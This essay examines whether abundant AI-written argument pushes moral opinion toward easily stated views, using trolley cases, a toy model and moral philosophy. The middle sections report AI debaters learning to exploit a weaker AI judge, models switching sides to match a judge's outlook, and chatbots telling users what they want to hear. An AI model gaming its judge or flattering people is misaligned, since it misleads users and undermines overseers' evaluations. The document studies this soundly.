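# Whether abundant AI-generated argument favours moral views that are easy to put into words

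## What makes a moral view easy or hard to put into words, and what AI changes

Some moral views can be defended with a short argument that almost anyone can repeat, while others rest on judgments that people hold firmly but struggle to explain. AI systems can now write a fluent case for nearly any moral position with almost no effort. One worry is that this will shift moral opinion toward the views with short arguments, whether or not they are right. Others argue that much of past moral progress came from explicit argument, often against strong intuitions. Two imaginary cases that philosophers have argued over for decades illustrate the worry.

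A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put versions of the two cases to about 2,600 visitors to a website. They found that 89% judged it permissible to turn the trolley, but only 11% judged it permissible to push the man. Most of those who judged the cases differently could not give a reason that accounted for the difference.

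Later studies found a smaller gap. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) found that people in every country favoured the sacrifice more often at the switch than on the footbridge, but the country averages were 81% and 51%. Their participants were volunteers on a popular website, and about a third were young, college-educated men. They were also asked what the man at the scene should do, which is a stronger judgement than what he may do. Even so, 51% is far above the earlier 11%, and Awad and colleagues cite other data in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen for decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The finding that people judge the two cases differently is among the most solid in this field, but the finding that most people refuse to push is less certain, and opinion on pushing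 was changing well before chatbots were available.

The argument for pushing the man in the footbridge case is that five deaths are worse than one and that a person who can bring about the less bad outcome should do so. This is a compact argument, one that needs only a few explicit premises and little background. Its premises are statable reasons, considerations that an ordinary person can put into words and pass on to someone else. The case against pushing is often only the verdict that it would be wrong. For many people this verdict is a moral intuition, a moral judgment that comes to mind without conscious inference and that its holder may be unable to explain. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, by the psychologist Haidt (2001), describes the same thing in a different setting. People who hear of two adult siblings who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and no regrets,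 usually condemn them at once. They then offer reasons, such as inbreeding or emotional harm, that the story has already ruled out, and many end by saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is.

### A principle that is hard to state

Philosophers' best-known attempt to put the intuition about the footbridge into words is double effect, the principle that harm intended as a means is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect. On the footbridge, the man's death is part of the plan, since his body stops the trolley. The death on the side track does nothing to save the five, and the bystander at the switch would prefer that track to be empty.

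The principle probably captures only some of what people are responding to. The two cases also differ in that pushing the man involves physical contact and creates a new threat to him, whereas throwing the switch redirects an existing threat. To remove those differences, Hauser and colleagues wrote a pair of cases in which the agent always throws a switch and only the victim's role changes. When the harm was a side effect, 72% judged the act permissible, compared with 56% when it was a means. This 16-point gap is a fifth of the size of the gap between the original cases.

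The doctrine of double effect takes some work to state carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions. The act must be good in itself, or at least indifferent. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. And there must be a grave enough reason to put up with the bad effect. Each condition needs further explanation, and the line between means and side effect is hard to draw. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagines a party of cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the only exit. They have dynamite, but they obviously could not plead that they meant only to blow him out of the hole and merely foresaw that he would die. Foot thought that defenders of double effect would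 agree, but would have considerable trouble saying how close an effect must be to what the agent intends before it counts as intended too.

People come to accept the doctrine of double effect mostly by considering cases. They compare a bomber who aims at civilians with one who aims at a factory and foresees the same number of civilian deaths, they feel a difference, and the principle seems to fit. This makes the doctrine a good example of a hard-to-state view, meaning a moral position supported mostly by intuitions, experience or judgment of cases rather than by reasons that can be stated.

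### Ease of statement, persuasiveness and merit

Whether a moral view has a short, clear argument behind it, whether it is persuasive, and whether it is right are separate questions. A view with such an argument may be more persuasive, and a persuasive view may be more likely to be right. Persuasiveness is how far an argument changes the minds of people who read or hear it, whatever its merit. The merit of a moral position is how strongly all the considerations that bear on it support it, including those nobody has managed to state.

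*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes a case in which an easily stated argument fails to persuade. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up, and he declines to give up his life for them. The argument for operating anyway is, word for word, the compact argument for pushing. It is easy to follow, but everyone Thomson asked about the case rejected its conclusion.

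An argument can also be short and attractive and still fail. Foot had asked why the driver of a runaway tram may steer toward one man to avoid five, when it would be monstrous to kill one innocent person to save five others. Her answer, in Thomson's paraphrase, was that killing is worse than letting die. A surgeon who could save five patients only by killing someone else must choose between killing one and letting five die, so he must not operate. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible. Thomson called this "simple, straightforward, and very attractive", but offered a counterexample in which a bystander can throw a switch to divert the tram from five people to one. He would be killing one person rather than letting five die, so Foot's principle would forbid him to throw the switch. Thomson thought that he may. If she was right, Foot's principle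 was false despite its clarity and appeal.

By 2008 Thomson had changed her mind and held that the bystander must not turn the trolley. She presumably found her reasons convincing both times, but she cannot have been right both times. So how convincing an argument is, even to the person best placed to judge it, is weak evidence of how good it is.

It is hard to show that a moral view has merit but is difficult to state, because nobody can do so by writing out the reasons. The case of the surgeon who could save five patients by taking a young man's organs comes close to showing this. Hardly anyone doubts that he must leave the young man alone, but attempts to explain why keep failing. Thomson tried the idea that the surgeon uses the young man, because he could not save the five if the young man had never existed, while the bystander who diverts a trolley from five people does not use the man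 on the side track. She then imagined a side track that rejoined the main line, where only the one man's body would keep the trolley from reaching the five. The bystander now needs him too, and Thomson still thought that the bystander could divert the trolley. The verdict about the surgeon seems better supported than any of the principles offered to explain it.

However, being hard to put into words doesn't make a moral view wise. Haidt reports that in a study of sexual morality he ran with Matthew Hersh, conservatives were more likely than liberals to run out of reasons while defending their judgments, and that the differences were largest on homosexuality. For anyone who now thinks condemning homosexuality was a mistake, this is an example of a view that was firmly held, hard to explain and wrong.

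Researchers can measure how easily people state a moral view and how many people an argument persuades, but they have no comparable way to measure the view's merit. An experiment may show that arguments move people away from an intuition without showing whether those people have lost knowledge or got rid of a prejudice.

### Short and long views in every moral theory

The prediction at issue, which this report calls the drift, is that moral opinion will move toward positions with compact arguments, regardless of merit. It is easily mistaken for a prediction that everyone will become a utilitarian, because the compact argument in the trolley cases is the one for saving the greater number.

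Very different moral views can be stated in a few words. Consequentialist views, such as "Minimise suffering", hold that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes. The best known is utilitarianism, which counts total well-being. Deontological views, such as "Never kill", hold that duties or rights require or forbid some acts even when doing otherwise would bring better outcomes. "Whatever consenting adults do is permissible" is popular with people who would reject both of these rules, and it can be defended in one sentence, on the grounds that nobody else is harmed and the people involved agreed.

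The doctrine of double effect is deontological, like "never kill", but stating it takes four conditions and a theory of intention. Loyalty, reverence and tact are even harder to put into words. What a person owes an old friend who has behaved badly depends on their history together, and someone who knows exactly what to do may be unable to state a rule for it. Most people would find it odd to treat a grandparent's ashes as garden waste, but few could give an argument for why. Someone who had to follow a written list of what tact requires would probably not be very tactful.

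Even closely related moral principles can differ in how easily people put them into words. In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) studied three principles that don't involve counting lives. People readily explained their judgments by saying that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, or that harm by physical contact is worse than harm at a distance, but they rarely mentioned the difference between harm used as a means and harm caused as a side effect. Putting a principle into words can also lead people to reject it. According to Cushman and Greene, in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, people who notice that physical force has swayed their judgment often decide that it should not have. One participant wrote that the earlier verdict was "hard to justify now".

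Moral views also tend to grow longer as their holders meet hard cases. Augustine held to a simple prohibition on killing, even in self-defence. Aquinas wanted to allow self-defence, so he distinguished saving one's own life from the death of the attacker, which is the origin of the doctrine of double effect. If opinion drifts toward brief views, it may therefore drift toward crude versions of every theory, "never kill" as much as "save the most". Most experiments would not detect this, because they use sacrificial dilemmas like the footbridge, where the brief answer is also the utilitarian one, and so cannot distinguish a shift toward brevity from a shift toward utilitarianism.

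### What AI changes

Short moral arguments have always spread easily. Writing a competent case for a moral position used to take anywhere from an afternoon to a career, but with AI it takes a one-sentence instruction.

The effect of making text so much easier to produce is already visible in science. On October 1, 2026 arXiv, the server on which researchers post papers ahead of peer review, began to limit each author to two new submissions a month. Announcing the change in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and that AI tools had put it in doubt. Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and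 moderators. The cap, which does not limit the number of authors, did not reverse the trend: Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October.

Submissions were climbing long before chatbots, and Boboris describes AI as only one cause of the increase. The same mechanism should apply to moral arguments, though they differ from scientific papers. When arguments become much easier to write but no easier to read, people meet far more of them than they can examine. A case that readers can grasp at a glance then has an advantage over one that takes patience or a particular upbringing to understand.

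AI also changes how arguments are fitted to their readers. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which pushes the chatbots toward text that readers approve of. Raters can tell at once whether an argument is clear and pleasant to read, but they can seldom tell whether it has merit. If they reward clarity, this training might speed the drift toward moral views that are easy to put into words. It might also slow the drift, because raters who are attached to an intuition they cannot defend may give the highest ratings to answers that don't challenge it.

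People disagree about how abundant AI-generated argument will affect moral opinion and whether the effect would be bad. Some expect it to push opinion toward views that are easy to state, because people who can't put their view into words can't answer the many fluent arguments against it. Others worry mainly about what would be lost, because they think hard-to-state intuitions carry moral knowledge, built up from experience that no list of premises contains. Defenders of explicit argument answer that it drove much of past moral progress, and that many of the intuitions it defeated deserved to be rejected. And some think the shift can be avoided, since AI that can argue for any view can also help people find words for what they have so far only felt.

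## The case that cheap argument pushes moral opinion toward what is easily stated

People who expect the drift need not suppose that anyone wants it, or that AI systems favour a particular moral theory. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral views differ in how much of their support people can state.
2. Public discussion, and discussion with AI systems, passes on mainly the support that people state.
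3. AI greatly increases the number of these exchanges.
4. AI systems trained on human approval learn to produce whatever convinces people.
5. So views with more statable support will gain ground, whatever their merit.

All four premises are empirical, but some are more certain than others. The first is hard to dispute, since Cushman, Young and Hauser found such differences even between closely related principles.

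The second premise is nearly true of a chat window, where people exchange only words, but less true elsewhere. Children learn much of their morality by watching adults, and a student nurse may learn more about respect from seeing an older nurse wash a patient than from a lecture on dignity. Words can also do more than state reasons. A chatbot defending the refusal to push the man off the footbridge could describe his walk home and the hand on his back, and this might move a reader without giving any premises. The argument therefore holds only if explicit reasons make up a large and growing share of moral discussion, and they may not.

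The third premise is the least controversial, and the extra exchanges seem to change minds. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes a study of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. AI systems were better than expert humans at changing people's minds about policy and about how much to give to charity, although humans could match them when the researchers put artificial limits on the AI. Separate experiments address which moral views gain from this.

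The fourth premise also has direct evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained AI debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Researchers can catch this in mathematics by comparing the verdict with the right answer, but they have no answer key for ethics.

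The step from these premises to the conclusion is less secure than the premises. Compact arguments are not the only thing that convinces people, and flattery may work better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four AI models which side of a contested question they would rather defend. The models frequently switched to the judge's side when the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with their earlier answers, but seldom switched without such a description. Chatbots that treated their users this way would reinforce each person's existing moral views rather than move them toward views that are easy to state.

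### A model with invented numbers

A toy model, which is the author's own and uses invented numbers, shows how opinion could shift although nobody has learned anything about the merit of either view. View A is something like "save the greater number", with a statable support of 4 and an intuitive pull of 1. View B is something like the refusal to push, with a statable support of 2 and an intuitive pull of 5. Suppose that people give weight *w* to stated reasons and 1 − *w* to intuition. The overall strength of each view is then:

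- View A: 4*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 3*w*
- View B: 2*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 3*w*

Someone who gives the two equal weight (*w* = 1/2) prefers B, by 3.5 to 2.5. The views tie at *w* = 2/3, and at *w* = 3/4 A leads by 3.25 to 2.75. The calculation doesn't include the merit of either view, so it would be the same whether A were a crude rule displacing a wise judgment or the case against slavery displacing a comfortable prejudice.

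AI might raise *w* in several ways. People who check their moral views with a chatbot get used to being asked why, and people who read many well-written cases may come to distrust views without one. Experiments can test whether having to give reasons changes judgments in this way.

The result also depends heavily on how much of B's support people can state. If B's defenders put one more point of that support into words, raising its statable support to 3, A would overtake only once *w* passed 4/5. If they put two more points into words, A would never overtake. The gap in statable support drives the drift in this model, so anything that narrows the gap weakens the drift.

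A second calculation concerns repetition. Suppose 20% of people hold a view, so the odds that a random person holds it are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Suppose also that each round of public exchange raises those odds by 5%. After about 28 rounds the odds reach 1, so half the population holds the view. This takes about a generation if each round lasts a year, but only a little over six months if each lasts a week. AI could bring this about just by adding rounds, without making any argument better.

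However, the calculation assumes that the twentieth round moves people as much as the first, which is doubtful. Most people have heard an argument that struck them the first time and bored them after that. If each round had half the effect of the one before, the view would never reach 22% of the population, however many rounds AI added. So whether repetition matters depends on whether AI can keep finding arguments that are new to people.

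### Why equal numbers of arguments need not cancel out

An obvious objection is that a chatbot will write a case for B as readily as for A. If a public consultation once received fifty letters on each side and now receives fifty thousand on each side, why would either side gain?

Equal numbers of arguments on each side cancel out only if the arguments are equally forceful. Suppose that in each round, one argument for view A multiplies the odds that a person holds A by 1.26, and one argument for view B divides them by 1.20. Each round then raises the odds by 5%. If a fifth of the population holds A at the start, about half will hold it after 28 rounds, even though each side has made 28 arguments. The difference in force hardly mattered when there were few exchanges, but its effect grows with the number of exchanges.

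Given this reply, believers in the drift have to show that arguments for easily stated views are, on average, more forceful than arguments for hard-to-state ones. Showing that A's case is shorter or clearer is not enough, because if the arguments on both sides are equally forceful on average, adding more of both changes nothing.

People may also learn to discount arguments. If they know that anyone can get a fluent case for anything, they have less reason to be impressed by one or embarrassed at having no answer to it. Thomson's surgeon case shows that people can resist an easily stated argument. In the toy model, those who rejected the argument kept *w* low. It is harder to say how long they would keep it low after months of polite, patient rebuttal.

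### When debate favours the truth

AI safety researchers have studied a closely related problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue over the answer to a question in front of a human judge, and using the judge's verdict to train them. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that even a judge who knew much less than the debaters could pick out the right answer.

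Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple mathematical model to find out when this hope is justified. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, and the right answer to a question depends on some of them. Two debaters, who know all the features, each give an answer and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, up to *N* each. The judge knows beforehand how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on the revealed features to reach a final estimate. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins. The model leaves out lying about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check.

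If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the true answer wins the debate. Either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help, leaving the judge nothing to guess, so both debaters do best to give the right answer from the start. If even one more feature matters, this is no longer guaranteed. Kovařík and Carey prove that the judge's estimate can then be as wrong as possible, and that for some questions it will be wrong by half the scale on average.

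Some of the questions that debate gets wrong are ones they call unfair, because one side needs more complex arguments than the other. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" only if ten things are all true, and each is as likely as not, so the judge starts by giving "yes" a chance of 1 in 1,024. If all ten are in fact true, the honest debater has to reveal every one to prove it, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. If the judge stops listening after five turns each, the honest debater has revealed only five, which raises the chance of "yes" to just 1 in 32. Whether to forgive an old friend could be a question of this kind, if forgiving him is right only because of ten facts about the friendship together, and the case against is that he lied.

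A debater can also stall by raising objections that take one turn to make and several to answer, so the judge loses patience while the honest debater is still answering. Foot's story of the trapped cavers is such an objection to double effect. It takes a couple of sentences to tell, but a proper reply needs a theory of intention.

Debate does better where considerations are independent, so that each one adds to or subtracts from the judge's confidence. Both debaters should then use their strongest points first, and the judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides have left unsaid. In another invented example, A has two considerations in its favour, with strengths of 3 and 1, while B has six with a strength of 1 each. B has more support overall, by 6 to 4, but if each side gets two turns, A wins by 4 to 2. With four turns each they tie, and with six B wins.

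Lengthening a bad debate fixes it as long as the debaters can reveal every feature that matters, which Kovařík and Carey assume. This assumption fails when a view is hard to state. If nobody can put four of B's six considerations into words, A wins 4 to 2 however long the debate goes on.

Kovařík and Carey also have a more reassuring result. Even a short debate ends close to the truth if the importance of the features falls steeply, with each mattering half as much as the one before. So leaving out the considerations that people cannot state does little harm if they are mostly minor. The drift would do serious harm only if some of them are major, and the surgeon case is perhaps the best evidence that some are.

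A biased judge makes these failures more likely. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling bias as wrong starting probabilities, and warn that the bad outcomes they prove for worst cases might then become normal. In their model, wrong starting probabilities matter only while the judge still has to guess at some relevant features, and with a hard-to-state view the judge always does. The bias can work in either direction. A judge brought up to hold B will fill the gaps in B's favour, which is roughly how a view can survive on intuition when its holders can't defend it. A judge who has come to think that a view nobody can explain is probably a prejudice will fill them against B.

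### Concepts that people cannot formalise

Irving and colleagues saw part of this difficulty when they proposed debate. They admitted that people routinely reason with complex concepts "in ways that we cannot formalize", and that debates about questions involving these concepts are challenging to hold. When a concept works mechanically, as in a mathematical proof, a judge can check each step without understanding the whole, but nobody can check in this way whether a remark was a betrayal. Irving and colleagues also pointed out that a debate follows a single line of argument down to one disputed point, whereas many judgments depend on weighing several kinds of evidence together.

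They thought there might be a good reason to accept some of this loss. They argued that an AI system whose answers nobody can explain may be dangerous to rely on, even if it is the more capable one. This is a sensible rule for supervising powerful machines. Applied to moral questions, however, it would mean preferring views that people can state, for reasons unrelated to whether those views are right.

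Their main doubt about moral debates was whether people could be talked out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, which is the reverse of the worry about the drift. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, which makes them hard to move with any argument, good or bad. If that tendency is strong enough, both hard-to-state views and prejudices are safer from argument than believers in the drift suppose.

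### What experiments on AI debate have found

The best recent evidence in favour of debate comes from Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments with 507 people. Participants answered questions on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Two copies of the same AI model then argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. The share of participants who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Participants who heard a single AI advocate, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, did not improve.

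This counts against a general fear that abundant AI argument makes people's opinions worse. When both sides had equal space, people moved toward the truth, even though many had started out on the wrong side. But the result is weaker evidence about morality, because every question had a known right answer, and the evidence for that answer could fit into a few hundred words. Even then, the participants ended up less than eight points better than guessing. Someone who asks a chatbot to argue for one moral view is also more like the participants who heard a single advocate, and those participants gained nothing.

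AI judges did worse than people. Debate raised the accuracy of one model, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, though with only three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be chance. These results bear on the fourth premise because developers can use AI judges in place of people to train other systems. A model trained that way would learn what convinces the judge, including any mistakes the judge tends to accept.

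The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues come closer to the moral case. Four AI models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, taken largely from collections of moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. When the debaters argued simultaneously and each took both sides in turn, an average of about 85% of the judge's verdicts on a question still went to the same side, whichever models were arguing, so something other than the debaters' skill was settling most of these debates. The researchers suspect the judge's prior beliefs, but they also note that some positions may be easier to defend. Either would consistently favour one side even when both had equal time, which is what the argument for the drift requires. But nobody measured whether the favoured positions had more support that can be put into words than the opposing ones.

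Another of their findings fits poorly with the simplest version of the drift. The models won more often when they argued for the position they had endorsed beforehand. Yet a different AI model that compared individual arguments rated those for the opposite position as clearer and more relevant, so the clearer arguments were not the more persuasive ones. This is only a hint, since no human judged the debates or the arguments, but it is a reason not to assume that clarity persuades people.

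The same experiments produced a warning sign described by Kovařík and Carey, who had shown that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth when it matters a lot who speaks last. When the second debater could see the first one's argument before replying, the judge favoured the second debater in all but one pairing of models. The bias may be specific to that judge, but it suggests that on contested moral questions the form of the exchange can matter as much as its content.

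It is also unclear how well any judge will cope as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 research that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate worked best of the four for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap widened.

### Persuasion that outruns philosophical competence

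Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about AI and the nature of philosophy, expects AI to pull ahead of human judges in persuasion without becoming correspondingly good at philosophy. He made this case in comments on an online forum, in a discussion of how to improve the long-run future that Tremlett opened in April with *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026). Training an AI system takes either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get. Programming has both, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, but philosophy has neither. AI may therefore become very good at mathematics, science and manipulating people while remaining poor at philosophy. Dai thinks it could even set philosophy back, if AI systems are better at inventing plausible ideas and convincing people of them than at making real progress.

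In another comment, Dai describes philosophical inquiry as a tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies. The tree grows exponentially, so if every argument invites three replies, there are 59,049 lines of argument after ten steps. Nobody can follow them all, so philosophers rely on intuition to decide which are worth pursuing. Even those who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions. AI can produce arguments much faster than people can, but it may be bad at choosing which lines to pursue, and the resulting literature may be too large for any human to read in time. Dai expects many people will then be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions for them.

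If Dai is right, hard-to-state judgment could lose its influence earlier than in the toy model, where people weigh an intuition against the stated reasons and the intuition is sometimes outweighed. On his account, intuition also guides which reasons people look for. If AI systems take over that choice and favour lines of argument that are easy to continue in words, considerations that are hard to express may never come up.

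In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good. He thinks this could take at least several decades, judging by how slowly related fields have progressed.

Others are more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog grants that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, but gives reasons to think that AI could still do good philosophy. Dai himself has observed that philosophy might speed up more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results. If AI became as good at philosophy as it is at persuasion, it could tell people when a neat argument had left out something important. Whether developers can train it to do so is an open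 question.

Dai's worry is also broader than the drift toward easily stated views. An AI system with great persuasive skill and poor philosophical judgment could lead people to long and obscure views as easily as to short ones. As evidence, he mentions that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear and that some people have reportedly developed delusions in conversation with them. Both are cases of AI persuading people of bad ideas, but the delusions, at least, are often long.

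## The case that hard-to-state intuitions carry moral knowledge

Abundant argument might lead people to abandon moral views they can't explain. This would matter only if some of those views were right for reasons their holders couldn't give. Otherwise the change would do little worse than replace one unsupported opinion with another, and it might remove some prejudices. Several philosophers have argued that unexplained judgments contain knowledge, though they disagree about where it comes from.

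### Inherited judgment and practical skill

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Burke (1790) opposed revolutionaries who wanted to rebuild a society from first principles. He defended what he called prejudice, meaning a judgment that people inherit and hold before they have examined it. He thought each person's own stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations and of ages". A custom that has lasted for centuries has been through more situations than any one thinker could imagine. Burke admired thinkers who looked for the "latent wisdom" in a prejudice and, when they found it, kept the prejudice along with the reason, because a reason alone may not move anyone to act.

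Whether this is a good argument depends on why customs last. If communities drop the customs that turn out badly, long survival is evidence of merit. But customs also last because they suit the people with the power to enforce them, as did those that upheld slavery and the subjection of women. Burke praised prejudice by remarking that thinkers who look for its latent wisdom seldom fail to find it. But if the search nearly always succeeds, its success is weak evidence that a particular prejudice is wise.

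A clever person might eventually put Burke's latent wisdom into words, but the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that some knowledge can't be put into words at all. In his essay "Rationalism in Politics" (1947) he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules and learn from a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use and is learned by working alongside someone who has it. A cookery book contains technique, but it is useful only to a reader who already knows roughly how to cook. Oakeshott held that every activity, including politics, needs both kinds of knowledge, and that modern "Rationalists" wrongly suppose that technical knowledge is the only kind.

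On this view, moral arguments written by a chatbot are like cookery books. Someone who learned morality mainly from them might know many rules and still be bad at telling which one a situation calls for. But the comparison is imperfect, because practice builds skill only where it exposes mistakes, and moral life exposes only some of them. A cook soon finds out whether a dinner is good, but someone who misjudges what he owes an old friend may never learn of the mistake if the friend just stops calling.

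### Virtue without rules, and what reflection can destroy

The philosopher John McDowell gave a more general reason to think that written rules will fall short. His paper "Virtue and Reason" (1979) considers a kind person, who reliably sees what kindness requires. McDowell argued that however carefully someone tried to write this person's knowledge down as rules, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically struck even their author as wrong. For example, kindness may require telling one friend the truth about his novel and sparing another, and a rule that exempts fragile friends will soon need further exceptions.

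McDowell used an example from Wittgenstein to argue that a kind person can act consistently without following an underlying rule. A pupil who has learned to keep adding 2 gets to 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that he is doing the same thing as before. The teacher can offer a further rule to correct him, but he can misread that one too. So even in arithmetic, people who continue correctly rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and we still consider arithmetic rational.

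In *Attunement and Reason*, a paper that discusses McDowell, Wu proposes that much of what philosophers call moral perception is really moral attention. On this view, a kind person needs only a readiness to notice the guest who has gone quiet, not a mysterious faculty. This makes the knowledge a little easier to share, because someone who can't state a rule can often point to what she noticed.

McDowell's argument shows that moral knowledge could exist without rules, but not that any particular intuition is knowledge. A snob may have a fine sense of who belongs at a dinner table that is equally impossible to reduce to rules. McDowell starts from a person who is kind, but most moral disputes are about whether someone's confident judgments reflect moral knowledge or mere prejudice.

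Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, thought that people could have moral knowledge and then lose it by thinking about it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he discussed words such as "coward", "treachery" and "gratitude", which both describe and judge. In a close-knit traditional society, he argued, people who use such words competently and correct one another's mistakes can know that an act was dishonourable. Then somebody asks whether they should judge one another in terms of honour at all. Nothing in the concept of honour answers this, and people who can't find an answer may stop using the concept. They have then lost what they knew, although nobody has shown it to be false.

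In the toy model of the drift, a view loses ground because a rival has more support that can be put into words. On Williams's account, a view may lose ground without a rival if people are asked "why?" often enough. But a concept can carry knowledge in Williams's sense without being worth keeping. A society that stops calling unmarried mothers "ruined" loses its ability to tell, by its old standards, who is ruined, and few people would want that ability back. Williams did not recommend avoiding reflection. He thought that people who have begun to reflect cannot decide to stop, and that some concepts don't deserve to survive reflection.

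### Intuition as learning from experience

These defences leave it unclear how intuitions come to contain knowledge. *Moral Experience* describes moral empiricism, the view that experience of particular situations can reveal moral truths that nobody could reach by reason alone. Rationalists reply that experience only tells people about non-moral facts, such as who got hurt. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) offers empiricists a mechanism. Railton draws on neuroscience to argue that the emotional system behind intuitions is a flexible learning system that keeps revising its estimates of how good or bad the available options are, whereas psychologists had been describing intuitions as fast, automatic reactions.

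Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes such learning as a process in which an animal constantly forms expectations and corrects them when they fail. A rat that explores a maze builds a mental map, and while it rests, its brain activity retraces routes through the maze, including shortcuts it has never taken. At a fork, its brain activity represents each path ahead. If the rat has chosen one and doesn't hear the food tray click, the activity can spread to represent the other path, and the rat turns round. Railton thinks people learn about one another through processes of this general kind, helped by the ability to imagine how others feel. For example, someone who expects a laugh at a joke but sees a wince changes the next joke slightly.

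An intuition formed in this way sums up thousands of small corrections, most of them forgotten, so its holder can't be expected to list the reasons for it. Railton applies this to the siblings in Haidt's story, who slept together once and came to no harm. According to Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Railton compares them to people playing Russian roulette with their relationship. They were lucky, and people who condemn them without being able to say why may be responding to the risk.

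Railton also thinks moral learning can lead people's intuitions away from what their community believes. His example, as Greene reports it, is the rapid change in American views of same-sex marriage. Many people changed their minds because relatives, friends and colleagues came out, and they found that they cared about these people. If Railton is right, one hard-to-state intuition replaced another without much help from argument.

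But Railton says that poor, unrepresentative or biased experience produces intuitions with the same faults. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to his work, concludes that even if intuitions come from very sophisticated learning, philosophers aren't entitled to rely on one without giving some reason to trust it.

Greene makes a related point using Railton's story of a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury, drops her usual detached manner and wins by speaking from the heart. Her intuition was excellent, but it was about how to persuade people. A prosecutor with an even better feel for the jury could have played on the jurors' racial fears and convicted an innocent man.

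### Kass and the repugnance at cloning

After Ian Wilmut and his colleagues announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, polls showed overwhelming opposition to cloning people. Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who had turned to ethics, argued that the public's disgust was a form of insight. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), expanded from a 1997 article, he concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give a fully adequate argument for the horror of incest between father and daughter, of mutilating a corpse or of eating human flesh. He concludes that widespread repugnance is evidence of a violation, and that the burden of proof falls on those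 who want to call it superstition.

Kass also complained about a similar drift toward moral views that are easy to put into words, more than two decades before chatbots could write arguments on request. Many leading bioethicists had sat on national commissions where, he wrote, utilitarianism was the only moral vocabulary all the members would accept, and worries that went beyond harm and consent counted as merely "symbolic".

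Kass also lists rape and murder, but these don't help his case, because most people can easily say what is wrong with them. The corpse is a better example, because the dead person feels nothing and the horror remains even if no relative ever finds out. The larger problem is that Kass gives no test for telling the crucial cases from the others. The New Atlantis' *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, which is sympathetic to such taboos, calls the sentiments behind them "wise but not explicit" and admits that they are not always reliable.

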